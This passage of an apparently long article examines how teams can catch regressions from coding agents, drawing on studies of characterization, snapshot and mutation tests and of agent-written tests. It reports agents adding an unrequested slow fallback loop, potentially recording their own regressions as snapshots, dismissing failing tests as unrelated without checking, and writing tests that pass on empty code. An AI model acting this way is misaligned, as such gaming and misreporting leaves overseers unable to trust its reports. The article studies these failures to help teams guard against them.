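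A coding agent starts every task as a newcomer, unless someone has given it notes from earlier tasks. Zechner adds that an agent's search misses more of the relevant code as the codebase grows, whichever search tool it has. Agents can also be unhelpfully cautious. Pron asked one to maintain a data structure so that the program could avoid a slow loop. The agent did so, but it also kept the slow loop as a fallback in case it had maintained the structure incorrectly. A later bug in the structure would be hard to find because the program would still give correct answers, but slowly.

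A team can impose some caution on the agent by limiting the size of a change, requiring a person's approval for certain files, or telling the agent to list everything that reads an output before altering it. These rules work best when somebody already knows which parts of the program are delicate.

### Slow release and blame

Kernel developers publish several release candidates, which are trial versions, before each final release. In early 2026, Torvalds wanted some late fixes to go into the eighth candidate rather than after it, so that they would get a week of testing and he could remove them if they caused problems. A team can hold an agent's changes in a trial version in the same way, however capable the agent is. This helps only if people use the trial version for real work and it contains few enough changes to trace a problem to the one that caused it.

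Kernel developers are also held responsible for what they break. For changes to interfaces inside the kernel, Torvalds's rule is that "Whoever broke something gets to fix it too." Regressions are a normal part of development, but developers are expected to admit them. In 2017, after developers of the security component AppArmor had disputed a regression for three weeks, Torvalds announced that their change would be reverted and that their further changes would have to wait until they understood the rule.

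Zechner thinks this kind of pressure is a large part of what keeps human code in order. People dislike the trouble their mistakes cause them, so they eventually clean up the code, or somebody fires them and another person does it. An agent loses nothing when a customer complains. A company can hold the person who approved the agent's change responsible, which gives that person a reason to check it, but the agent will apply the lesson in later work only if somebody records it in a test or a note.

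### How often people break things

Even with all these habits, people still have a high error rate. Yin and colleagues found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of tasks that run at once, the figure was 39%. Not all of these are regressions, because some incorrect fixes only fail to fix the original bug. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes an estimate by the software researcher Capers Jones that about 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs.

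*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,798 pull requests from agents with 1,026 from people, all to Python projects on GitHub. It found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of the agents' file patches (the changes a pull request makes to one file) and 7.40% of the people's. By pull request, the figures were 11.3% and 21.18%. The human pull requests were much larger, with about 36 patches each compared with five for the agents, so they had more chances to break something.

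The researchers' detector compares the structure of the code before and after each change and looks for 17 patterns, such as a function losing its name or gaining a parameter, which may break other programs that call it. Two of the researchers checked 94 of the detected cases by hand, and each confirmed about 95%. However, the detector counts a change even if no other program uses the function, and it doesn't distinguish deliberate changes from accidental ones. It also doesn't check behaviour, so it would report nothing if the billing agent moved column F without altering the name or parameters of any function.

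The comparison changes when split by type of work. Refactoring means reorganising code without intending to change its behaviour, and chores are routine upkeep.

| Type of work | Agents' patches with a potential breaking change | People's patches with a potential breaking change |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
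| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All five | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Agents did better than people on features and bug fixes and worse on the other three types of patch. Ferdous and colleagues don't give the number of patches of each type, but the percentages limit what each type's share could have been. The human average of 7.40% is close to the 7.74% for features, and every other human rate is 5.32% or lower, so at least 86% of the human patches must have been for features. By the same reasoning, refactoring and chores made up at most 19% of the agents' patches.

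This difference in the mix of work doesn't explain the agents' lower overall rate. If they had done the same mix as the people, at their own rate for each type of work, their average would still have been below 4%. But for a team that mostly wants an agent to tidy up an old codebase, the refactoring row is more relevant, and agents did worse there. Breaking changes in refactoring are also more likely to be mistakes, because refactoring should preserve behaviour, while a developer adding a feature may change a function on purpose. The agents in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

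### Volume as well as rate

Agents with a lower error rate than a person can still cause more breakage if they make many more changes. If a person submits 100 patches while a group of agents submits 1,000, then at the overall rates Ferdous and colleagues measured, the person's patches would include about 7 potential breaking changes and the agents' about 35.

Zechner considers the speed at which people and agents add mistakes a more important difference than the mistakes themselves. A person can add only so many in a day, and the problems they cause grow slowly enough for somebody to deal with them. Agents can write 20,000 lines of code in a few hours, and if no person is following the work, small faults build up unnoticed until a release deletes a user's data or nobody can add a feature. Zechner thinks two people with agents can make software as complex in weeks as large companies do in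 years. Zechner calls much of the evidence anecdotal, and it comes from March 2026, so the timescale may have changed.

Zechner recommends limiting the code agents write each day to what people can review, and writing by hand the parts that define the system, such as its architecture and API. One person with agents can now produce more code than ten people can read, so Luu would instead put the effort into much heavier testing, and is comfortable shipping code that no person has reviewed.

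But Luu also warns that when agents make hundreds or thousands of changes a day, anything left unconstrained "will rapidly degrade". Luu has not managed to build a loop of agents that keeps improving software quality without outside feedback. The loop still needs occasional input from a person, or a partial release followed by a check of the error logs and support tickets.

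## Before the change: finding and recording the behaviour users depend on

Before a coding agent changes anything, a team can prepare some outside feedback by finding out what users do with the program and turning the most important parts into checks. The team lists the workflows, ranks them by importance, sees which ones the tests already protect, and records how the program behaves in the rest.

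### Listing and ranking the workflows

A workflow is a series of steps a user takes to get something done, such as exporting the month's invoices and adding them up. No single source lists every workflow. At the billing company, usage logs would show that customers export invoices mostly in the first days of the month, but not what they do with the file. Support tickets show some of this, because a customer who asks why the totals arrive as text must be pasting them somewhere. The access keys the company has issued show which customers have connected their own programs, and the documentation shows what the company has told people to expect.

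Only an interview or a look at the workbook would reveal that a formula adds up column F. Watching customers do their month-end work is probably more useful than asking what they need, since few people would think to mention a column's position.

The team then ranks the workflows by how much people use them and how much harm a failure would cause. The table shows an invented ranking for the billing program, with the most urgent workflow first.

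| Workflow | Use | If it breaks | What the tests check now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export invoices and add up the totals | 40 customers, monthly | Wrong accounts, perhaps for months | The total, found by column name |
| A customer's program fetches new invoices | 6 customers, nightly | Late payments | That the request succeeds |
| Print an invoice | 300 customers, daily | The customer sees the fault and calls support | The full printed text |
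| Change the colour of the invoice header | 15 customers, yearly | An ugly invoice | Nothing |

Printing has the most users, but it already has a thorough test and its failures are obvious. Workbook sums need a test more urgently, because a wrong sum could reach a tax return before anyone notices. A test for the header colour can wait and may never be needed. Turnbull, a software engineer who teaches search technology, similarly recommends that teams treat agent-written projects as inherited code and test them from the outside in, starting with the highest priorities.

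Ranking by use alone would neglect small groups of users. *Towards Supporting Open Source Library Maintainers with Community-Based Analytics* (Raj and Costa, 2025) compared ten popular Java libraries with 50 projects that depend on each. The projects used only 16% of the libraries' public methods on average, so a maintainer can leave most methods until later. But on average, about 55% of the methods in use were each used by only one of the 50 projects, and that project may depend on them heavily.

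Few maintainers collect this information. Of 20 open-source developers whom Raj and Costa surveyed, only four checked at least once a month or at every release how other projects used their library. One developer wrote that it would be difficult to find time for this.

### Comparing the list with the tests

Raj and Costa also checked whether each library's own tests ran the methods that other projects used. They report that the tests ran an average of 74% of these methods, though the counts they list work out at about 71%. Tests for Guava, Google's general-purpose Java library, ran 94% of its code but only 65% of the methods in use. Testing up to ten additional heavily used methods per library would raise the share of projects that rely only on fully covered methods from 32% to 58%.

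In *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, Paul and Holmes (2026) measured what tests check, not just what they run. They used a language model to list the behaviours that a library's documentation leads programmers to expect, and to compare each one with the tests. They estimate that at least 17.5% of those behaviours had no test in ten well-tested Java libraries. For example, one method is documented to return the same empty array every time, but its only test checks that the array is empty. The gaps also pointed to five inconsistencies, which the libraries' developers then fixed.

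A team could do this for its own manual with fairly little effort, but it would not find the column order, because the billing company never documented it.

### Characterization tests and golden files

In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers shows how to write a characterization test, which records what code currently does. The example is a function that seems to strip formatting tags from text, though its code is too tangled to be sure. The programmer passes in "plain text" and writes a deliberately wrong expected result. The test fails, and the programmer copies the actual result from the failure message into the test so that it passes. Feathers thinks the hardest part is separating the code from the rest of the program well enough to run it in a test.

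For the invoice export, the same method produces this test:

```python
def test_export_file():
    invoice = Invoice(number="1041", date="2026-03-02",
                      customer="Hill Ltd", net=100, tax=20)
    assert export([invoice]) == (
        "number,date,customer,net,tax,total\n"
        "1041,2026-03-02,Hill Ltd,100.00,20.00,120.00\n"
    )
```

The agent's currency column changes both lines of the file, so this test fails and the agent has to deal with the difference before the suite passes. However, the test also fails if the agent puts the currency at the end of each row, where it would do the bookkeeper no harm. After interviewing the bookkeeper, the team can write a narrower check:

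```python
def test_total_is_in_column_F():
    invoice = Invoice(number="1041", date="2026-03-02",
                      customer="Hill Ltd", net=100, tax=20)
    row = export([invoice]).splitlines()[1].split(",")
    assert row[5] == "120.00"    # counting starts at 0, so 5 is column F
```

This test passes if the currency comes last and fails if it comes after the customer's name. The test of the whole file is more brittle, but it also covers needs that nobody has discovered yet. It is reasonable to keep both tests for a top-ranked workflow.

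When the output is long, developers save it in a separate file, called a golden file or snapshot, and the test compares new output with the saved copy. Tools such as Jest, which tests JavaScript, automate this. Jest saves the snapshot on the first run and compares new output with it on every later run. If the test fails, the developer either fixes the program or accepts the new output as the snapshot.

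Snapshot tests catch changes that nobody thought to check for. Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, planted small faults in 51 JavaScript projects that use snapshot tests. The median project's full suite detected 36.5% of the faults, compared with 28.8% with the snapshot tests switched off. The difference may overstate the benefit, because teams without snapshots might have written other tests instead.

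In a survey by Fujita and colleagues, 28% of 60 experienced developers found large snapshot results hard to review, and 22% complained of false alarms. A date or random identifier in the output causes a false alarm on every run unless the test replaces it with a fixed value. A developer tired of false alarms may accept a new snapshot without reading it. If somebody deletes a snapshot, Jest saves a new one without comparing anything. An agent with permission to update snapshots can therefore record its own regression as the expected result, so a person should approve any change to a snapshot.

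Language models can write characterization tests in bulk, but a test is useful only if it runs and passes on the current program. *BreakGuard* (2026) applied this approach to programs that were about to update a library. Its best configuration left more than three-quarters of the methods without a usable test, mostly because the generated tests didn't compile.

### Recorded traffic and interface contracts

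Instead of inventing inputs, a team can save real requests and responses from the live system, remove personal data, and send the requests to the changed program to see whether the responses differ. These recordings contain cases that a developer might not invent, such as half-finished invoices and customer names with commas in them. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes a related tool, GILESI, which records the inputs and outputs of every call a program makes to its libraries while the program's tests run, and compares them across versions of the library.

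To replay recorded requests, the team needs a copy of the database as it was when the requests arrived, or the responses will differ because the data has changed. The team also has to stop the replayed requests from sending real emails or charging real cards. A recording only covers what users did while it was being made, so one from March contains no year-end reports.

An interface contract is a written description of what one program may send to another and what it will get back, such as the names and types of the fields in an invoice. The company can write it, or customers can supply examples of the responses their programs need, which the company then runs with its tests. Supplying examples suits the six customers whose programs fetch invoices every night. The bookkeeper has no program to supply examples from, so the company would have to add the column order to a contract itself.

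A contract that covers only names and types catches a missing field or a number that has become text, but it misses a change in a field's meaning, such as a total that no longer includes tax. Such changes are common. *Who Broke Me?* cites a count by Kong and colleagues in which changes in behaviour made up 68.1% of the breaking changes that maintainers had marked on npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. According to *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, tools that generate requests automatically without an explicit specification detect crashes but miss wrong results that raise no error.

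### Finding what the suite would still miss

Mutation testing checks whether the tests would detect a fault, by planting one and running them. Each faulty version of the program is a mutant. A typical one changes "equals" to "does not equal" in a single condition. If at least one test fails, the tests have killed the mutant, and otherwise it survives. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could kill them, and the score leaves these equivalent mutants out. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) gives the usual definition:

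mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The table applies six mutants to the invoice export. The original test is the one that looks up the total by column name.

| Mutant | Original test alone | With the test of the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| The total is net minus tax | Killed | Killed |
| Tax and total swap columns | Survives | Killed |
| The customer's name is blank | Survives | Killed |
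| Amounts lose their decimals | Survives | Killed |
| The export includes draft invoices | Survives | Survives |
| "If the count is above 0" becomes "if the count is not 0" | Equivalent | Equivalent |

A count can't be negative, so the last mutant changes nothing. The original test scores 1 ÷ (6 − 1) = 20%, and the two tests together score 4 ÷ 5 = 80%. The surviving mutant shows that the test's input needs a draft invoice. The test suite of Apache Ant, a tool for building Java programs, also scored 80%, killing 44 of 55 mutants in a study cited by *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026).

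A test suite with a high mutation score can still miss behaviour that users expect. Commons CSV is a Java library for reading and writing files like the invoice export. Its tests run 99.6% of its lines and have a mutation score of 95%, yet Paul and Holmes estimate that 9.1% of its expected behaviours are untested. Standard mutation tools make small, general edits, such as replacing a plus with a minus or emptying a block of code. They are unlikely to swap two columns, so a team that cares about column order has to create that mutant itself.

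Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing time. A five-minute test suite takes about 83 hours to run on 1,000 mutants, although running only the relevant tests for each mutant is much faster. A team can start with the code behind its highest-ranked workflows.

### How much ordinary test suites catch

Many teams let a service such as Dependabot propose new versions of the libraries they use, and accept an update if the tests pass. Hejderup and Gousios (2022), in *Can we trust tests to automate dependency updates?*, examined how much protection this gives. In the median of 521 Java projects, the tests ran 58% of the calls to libraries the project used directly. The figure fell to 21% when they included calls that reach those libraries' own dependencies, though their analysis may have counted some calls that never happen in practice.

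They then planted simple faults in the libraries that 262 of the projects used, creating 1,122,420 artificial updates. On average, the projects' tests detected 47% of the faults in direct libraries and 35% of those in indirect ones. The researchers planted faults only in functions that the tests already ran, so the tests would catch a smaller share of all faults. The average project's tests ran 55% of its direct calls, which suggests that they would catch about 26% of all faults in direct libraries (47% of 55%). This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different sets of projects, and one counts calls while the other counts faults.

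Hejderup and Gousios also reviewed 22 real updates by hand and judged four of them unsafe. The tests passed on three of the four. One of those three changed how a library scores the similarity of two texts, which would have broken the logic of a media server that relied on the scores. Their tool, which traces whether a program can reach the changed code, flagged all four unsafe updates but also 7 of the 15 safe ones.

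Newer measurements also show large gaps, but the gaps are easy to overestimate. *FIKA* (2026) reports that the tests of pdfbox, a Java library for PDF files, cover 60% of its code but reach only 18% of the places where it calls other libraries. Many of those calls only write log messages, so the gap matters less than it seems. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* cites a 2026 comparison in which existing test suites detected 17.2% of a set of real Python bugs. A collection of reported bugs makes any suite look worse than it is, because developers usually fix the bugs that their tests catch before anyone reports them.

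### Planting the faults that a company fears

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to write tests for kinds of fault that worry Meta. The system starts from a description of a concern, in this case past privacy faults. The model plants a similar fault in a class (a unit of code), and the system keeps the altered code, called a mutant, only if the program still builds and every existing test passes. The model then judges whether the mutant behaves differently from the original, because some mutants only added a comment about a bug that wasn't there. Finally, the model writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant.

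From 10,795 classes in Meta's Android apps, the system produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed. It judged 4,660 of them to be real changes in behaviour and wrote 571 tests. Engineers reviewed 191 tests and accepted 73%, although they considered only about 36% relevant to privacy. Almost half of the 571 tests (277) ran only lines of code that existing tests already ran, so a team that judged tests by coverage would have discarded them.

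The engineers' approval shows that they found the tests useful, not that the tests later prevented any failures. The approach also requires someone to describe the concern. If the billing company told such a system that "a customer's workbook reads the wrong column", the system might well produce the missing test, but the company would first have to know about the workbook.

### When the recorded behaviour is wrong

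*Empirical Characterization Testing* (ploeh blog, 2025) points out that the recorded behaviour isn't guaranteed to be correct or desirable. If a team records a wrong tax calculation in a test, the test will fail when somebody corrects the calculation, and an agent told to keep the tests passing may put the mistake back.

Forestwalk, a company that builds software with agents, extends the objection to code design in its essay *Test Coverage Won't Save You*. The essay argues that tests "ratchet behavioural sameness". If a codebase contains three ways of doing the same thing, tests written around all three make it harder to remove any of them, and the next agent copies what it finds. Forestwalk still considers tests necessary, and runs a nightly check for tests that protect choices the team has since abandoned.

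This problem is worst for tests that depend on a program's internals. A test that compares only the exported file lets an agent completely reorganise the code that produces the file. But it also makes the file format harder to change, and the format may be poor.

The usual advice is to decide what to do about a difference in behaviour rather than reject the change automatically. As a new programmer, Feathers fixed a bug, and users complained because they had depended on it. He concludes that a system in production "becomes its own specification", so developers need to know when they change its behaviour, even if they think the old behaviour was wrong. They can then restore the old behaviour, or update the record and warn the people affected.

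Some evidence from Meta suggests that deciding whether a change in behaviour is intended need not take long. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated tests that passed before a proposed code change and failed after it. They sent engineers short messages about 41 of these differences, asking whether each was intended. Eight turned out to be bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss an intended change. However, automatic filters had already removed many false alarms, and the system covered only changes it classified as risky. Reviewing a large collection of snapshots without such filters would take far more time.

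The record for the invoice export should include why the position of column F matters, such as in a comment beside the test, where both developers and agents can read it: "Customers add up this column in their own workbooks. Ask support before moving it." Asking only whether the change was intended would not be enough, because the company did ask for a currency column and a developer could truthfully answer yes.

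### What is expensive to record

Some behaviour is much harder to record than the contents of a file. Speed varies from run to run and depends on the amount of data, so a useful speed test needs about as much data as a large customer's account holds, and a generous time limit. A fault that depends on two users saving at the same moment may appear only once in thousands of runs. Recording year-end closing ahead of time means setting the clock forward in every part of the system that reads it. If a workflow passes through a bank or a tax office, the team has to simulate that service and keep the simulation up to date.

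A test can compare screenshots, but a slightly different font may make it fail, and a matching screenshot doesn't show whether a new customer can find the export button. If a feature uses a language model, its answers may be worded differently each time, so a test can't require an exact match with a recorded answer, and somebody has to decide which differences matter.

The company also can't record what customers do with a file after they download it. It could ask its largest customers for sample workbooks and recalculate them with each new version of the export. Smaller customers may have hundreds more, and the company will probably learn about most of them only when they stop working.

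## During the change: whether the agent's own tests close the gap

Even a well-prepared test suite leaves some behaviour unchecked. Coding agents often write new tests as they work, which could fill some of the gaps. These tests can catch slips, where the code doesn't do what the agent intended. They are much less useful when the agent has misunderstood the task, because it bases both the code and the expected results on the same misreading.

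Suppose the billing company gives its customers 30 days to pay, and asks the agent to add a fee to every invoice more than 30 days late. The agent counts from the invoice date instead of the due date. Its test creates an invoice dated 31 days ago and checks for a fee. The code adds the fee, so the test passes, and the company starts charging customers who are one day late.

### When the code and the test share a mistake

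Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, compared the results of agents' own tests with those of tests hidden from the agents. They gave ten agents, running on models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, written specifications for 73 features, each to be built in several stages. An agent's new code passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time when the last tests the agent ran had passed, and 45.2% of the time when they had failed. When the agent's own tests passed, the new code also passed the hidden tests about 71% of the time after a successful stage, but only 24.5% of the time after a failed one.

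The researchers also examined 239 stages in which the agent had inherited no failure, tested every stated requirement and passed its own tests, but failed the hidden ones. In 54% of these, the agent had misread the specification or got the logic wrong. In a random sample of 60, the agent always had the information it needed, because the specification stated or implied the right answer in 46 cases and the existing code implied it in the other 14.

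Tests based on a misreading can also reject correct code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports on test suites that four models wrote from a specification alone. Depending on the model, only 30% to 56% of the suites passed on a correct program written by people. The researchers also ran the suites on wrong programs that the same model had written for the same request. Claude Fable 5's suites detected 13% of these and GLM-5.2's detected 84%. These estimates are rough because Fable 5 had written wrong programs for only seven of the projects.

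Agents do better if they can revise their tests. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had three older models fill in missing functions in eight Python projects without seeing the projects' own tests. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 74% of the functions were correct when the agent wrote no tests, 80% when it wrote tests first but could not change them, and 91% when it could revise both tests and code for up to ten rounds. The agents rarely broke correct code to satisfy a wrong test, or dropped a good test to keep wrong code. Most of the functions that were still wrong passed the agent's own tests, so further rounds would probably not have fixed them.

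### Luu's comparison of testing instructions

In September 2026, Luu tested whether agents write better programs when told which testing method to use. Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had to implement the Zstd compression format from its published specification, in Rust. Luu compared 26 prompts, including one with no instruction about testing. Four more conditions used a skill, which is a file of instructions that the agent can open while it works. Each condition ran 80 times at each of two effort levels, for a total of about 4,800 runs. A run succeeded only if the program passed every hidden test.

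No condition did much better than the rest, and giving no instruction beat most of the alternatives. The table gives the ranks of some of the 30 conditions, with 1 as the best.

| Instruction | Place | What the agents mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| Luu's own short skill | 1 | Identified risky areas but seldom checked them independently |
| Property-based testing | 2 | Wrote simple tests, a few of which found bugs |
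| "Make no mistakes" | 6 | Worked as they did without instructions |
| No instruction | 9 | Wrote ordinary unit tests |
| Snapshot testing | 14 | Wrote ordinary unit tests and few snapshots |
| Test-driven development | 24 | Wrote twice as many tests, often easy ones |
| Lean 4, a proof tool | 26 | Proved simple facts about arithmetic |
| Differential testing (comparing two versions) | 28 | Put the same mistake in both versions |
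| Verus, a proof tool | 30 | Proved facts that had little to do with likely bugs |

Test-driven development means writing a failing test before the code that makes it pass. Agents told to do this had a failing test before writing much of the program in 67 of 160 runs, compared with none of the 160 runs without instructions. But their tests often avoided the hard cases. Zstd can split data into four streams, with a table for finding each one, and many agents tested this with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up the streams would still pass. Test-driven development also underperformed in a second experiment, on an email protocol. Luu had expected this, with 55% confidence, but isn't sure why it happened. The programmer Yossi Kreinin suggested that people who write tests first know less about which cases will be hard.

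In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that must hold for many generated inputs, such as that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Agents did better than average with the Proptest library and worse than average with QuickCheck, where 63 of the 160 runs checked only one rule. Agents also tended to generate completely random data, which a Zstd program rejects as invalid before running the code where bugs are likely. When Luu asked for fuzzing, which also uses random inputs, agents generated properly structured data in only 10 of 160 runs, but found real bugs in half of those.

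Formal methods, which prove properties of a program mathematically, ranked from fourth to last. Agents usually proved properties of simple arithmetic or an abstract model, and relied on ordinary tests for the program itself. One proof in Verus restated its assumptions as conclusions. Another tool, Kani, caught a non-trivial bug in the real code in one run out of 160.

In one run, an agent missed a bug in a part of its code that it had listed as risky. A Zstd program has to read some sequences of bits in the reverse of the order in which it wrote them. The agent worked out the result separately and reviewed its code, but it tested the code with a palindrome. A palindrome such as 1001 is the same in both directions, so the test passed even though the program got the order wrong. An input of 1101, which becomes 1011 when reversed, would have exposed the bug.

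Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking, since many failures had no clear cause. One skill appeared to do almost as well as no instruction, but in 16 of its 160 runs the agent opened the skill late or never opened it. All 16 succeeded, which raised the skill's score. When the skill did influence the agent, the results were below average. The experiment covered only one model, writing a new program from a detailed specification, so the order might differ for changes to existing software. Luu's reading of the runs is better evidence than the ranking, and it shows that naming a method rarely led the agents to use it well.

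### Tests that pass on broken code

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) set agents 90 test-writing tasks in real projects. The tests had to pass on the working code and fail after the researchers replaced the relevant code with a version that does nothing, a crude form of mutation testing. A language model also judged whether the tests covered the cases experts had listed. The best agent, Codex running on GPT-5.4, succeeded on 44% of the tasks.

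One task involved a function that applies rules to incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document management program. The researchers replaced the function's whole body with `return 0`. GPT-5.4's test used messages that the function had already handled, so it checked that the function returned 0, took no further action and left both messages in the mailbox. The broken version also meets these conditions. The experts' tests required the function to mark messages as read, delete them or move them, so those tests failed on the broken version.

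Agents usually tested what a function should do but rarely tested what it should leave unchanged, which is where regressions appear. Scores on a sample of the tasks rose with each release of Claude Opus from August 2025 to April 2026, so newer models probably do better.

*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) found weak checks or none in 80.2% of 86,156 changes to test files, all from pull requests that agents submitted up to July 2025. That figure overstates the problem, because the classifier read only the added lines and counted a bare true-or-false check as weak. In newly created files, the share with a strong check, such as a comparison with an expected value, ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

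People don't necessarily write better tests without an agent. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared about 114,000 merged pull requests within 391 Java projects. The odds that a new test contained a check were 1.71 times as high when an agent had helped with the pull request. But developers had also worked on these pull requests, and a check can still compare the wrong thing. Pull requests with an agent's help were also less likely to modify or delete existing tests, which fits Shang and colleagues' finding that agents had difficulty with outdated tests.

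According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), agents also use mocks heavily. Mocks stand in for real parts of a program, so they can hide faults in how those parts work together.

### Accepting right changes and rejecting wrong ones

Stricter tests catch more mistakes but may also reject good code. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, measured both effects on 619 problems from real projects. For each problem, they collected agent-written patches, on average 45 correct and 89 incorrect, as judged by the benchmark's official tests. They then had 12 agent configurations write tests for the problem and ran these tests on every patch. The table gives the results for four of the configurations.

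| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Problems with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column sets a very high standard, because one error among about 133 patches is enough to fail, and the researchers had removed the easiest problems. In practice, it matters more that the tests often reject correct patches. An agent that relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would have reason to rewrite about half of its correct patches, and each rewrite could break something that worked.

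One problem came from the web server Caddy, which failed to start if a certain setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject. It also required an error if the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The bug report mentioned neither the order nor the empty setting, so some of the "errors" in the table are disagreements about behaviour that nobody had specified.

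Better test writing seems to help with repair. Lu and colleagues trained a smaller model on examples of agents writing tests that separated right patches from wrong ones. The model then solved 71.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, up from 67.5%.

### Whether more tests give better results

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, ran six models on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the problems and wrote new tests for 83%. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% and wrote new tests for only 0.6%. They then changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage writing new tests.

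| Model | New tests | Solved before | Solved after | Change in text the model read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Encouraged | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Encouraged | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Discouraged | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | Discouraged | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the changes in the number of problems solved was statistically significant. Both models did slightly worse when discouraged from writing tests, so their tests may have helped a little, but they took a lot of resources. Many of the tests could hardly have failed, because they mostly printed values for the agent to read. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 25 print statements per problem and only 5 assertions. The study also measured only whether the agent solved its assigned problem, and a good test may be more useful later, when somebody else changes the code.

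Testing can have a larger effect when the software around the agent enforces it. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes a system that put a simple agent through cycles of testing and repair on 20 web applications. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 87.3%. In some runs, however, wrong test verdicts led to needless repairs and used up the agent's attempts before it reached the real defects.

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) directly counted the regressions that a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, introduced when given 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. With a standard prompt, its patches broke 6.08% of the tests that had passed before. Telling it to write tests first raised this to 9.94%. With both that instruction and a list of the existing tests related to each file, the rate was 1.82%.

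A few very bad patches account for much of the difference. With the test-first instruction alone, four patches caused 683 of the 799 test failures. Patches broke at least one test 30% of the time with the standard prompt and 33% of the time with either alternative. The list therefore seems to have made regressions less severe but not less common.

### An app with no test for its main action

An agent can write good tests and still leave out the most important one. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a social app, built with Claude Code, where people post about music albums. The agent wrote 154 end-to-end tests covering bookmarks, badges, tournaments and many other features, but none submitted a post through the form that users fill in. Eleven tests concerned posts but checked only that pages appeared. Other tests needed a post to like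 or bookmark, so the agent wrote a helper that created one by calling the server directly.

The project's instructions told the agent, in bold, to write a test for every new behaviour that users would see. The agent then wrote 113 more tests, for features such as tournaments and badges. It had built the posting form weeks before the instruction, so the rule arguably didn't apply to the form. Later, Meiklejohn found that much of the app worked without a login, and fixing this meant changing every page and server route. Several things broke, and the suite could not show whether people could still post.

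This is one developer's account from March 2026, and a current model might have noticed the gap. A company can check for the same problem by comparing the agent's tests with its own ranked list of workflows.

### Instructions worth giving

The evidence gives little support to general instructions. Asking for more tests or naming a method mostly changed how much the agents wrote, and "Make no mistakes" had no visible effect on their work. Specific instructions are more promising, although researchers have tested few of them directly. For the late fee, the company could tell the agent:

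| Instruction | Reason |
|---|---|
| "An invoice due on 1 March has no fee on 31 March and a fee on 1 April." | The expected result comes from someone who knows the rule |
| "List other ways to read this request, and test an input where they give different results." | Luu's skill, which finished first, included similar advice |
| "Run these existing tests for invoices and payments." | A list of related tests reduced breakage in the study by Alonso and colleagues |
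| "Test that paid invoices stay the same." | Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents rarely test what should not change |
| "Empty the new function, confirm that your tests fail, and restore it." | This exposes tests that pass when the code does nothing |
| "If you think a failing test has nothing to do with your change, run it on the original code." | Agents in the study by Wang and colleagues dismissed 321 of 367 failing results this way, but checked only 23 of them first |

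The agent should be free to correct the tests it has just written, since this helped in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. As with snapshots, a person should approve any change to the project's existing tests.

Luu gets better results by looking at an agent's first tests and adding a few sentences of guidance than by putting everything into the first prompt. Once a project has a sound testing structure, agents can add to it reasonably well with little supervision.

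## Judging one finished change: how far a passing test suite can be trusted

When an agent reports that it has finished and every test passes, somebody still has to decide whether to accept the change. The best evidence on how often such a change is wrong comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for comparing agents. Benchmarks use tests to grade this work, and since 2024 researchers have repeatedly rechecked passing patches for mistakes.

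### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began with a problem that somebody reported on GitHub and that developers fixed in a pull request. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs two groups of hidden tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. They check that the patch does what the report asked for.
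- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developers' fix. They check that existing behaviour survived, as far as a test covers it.

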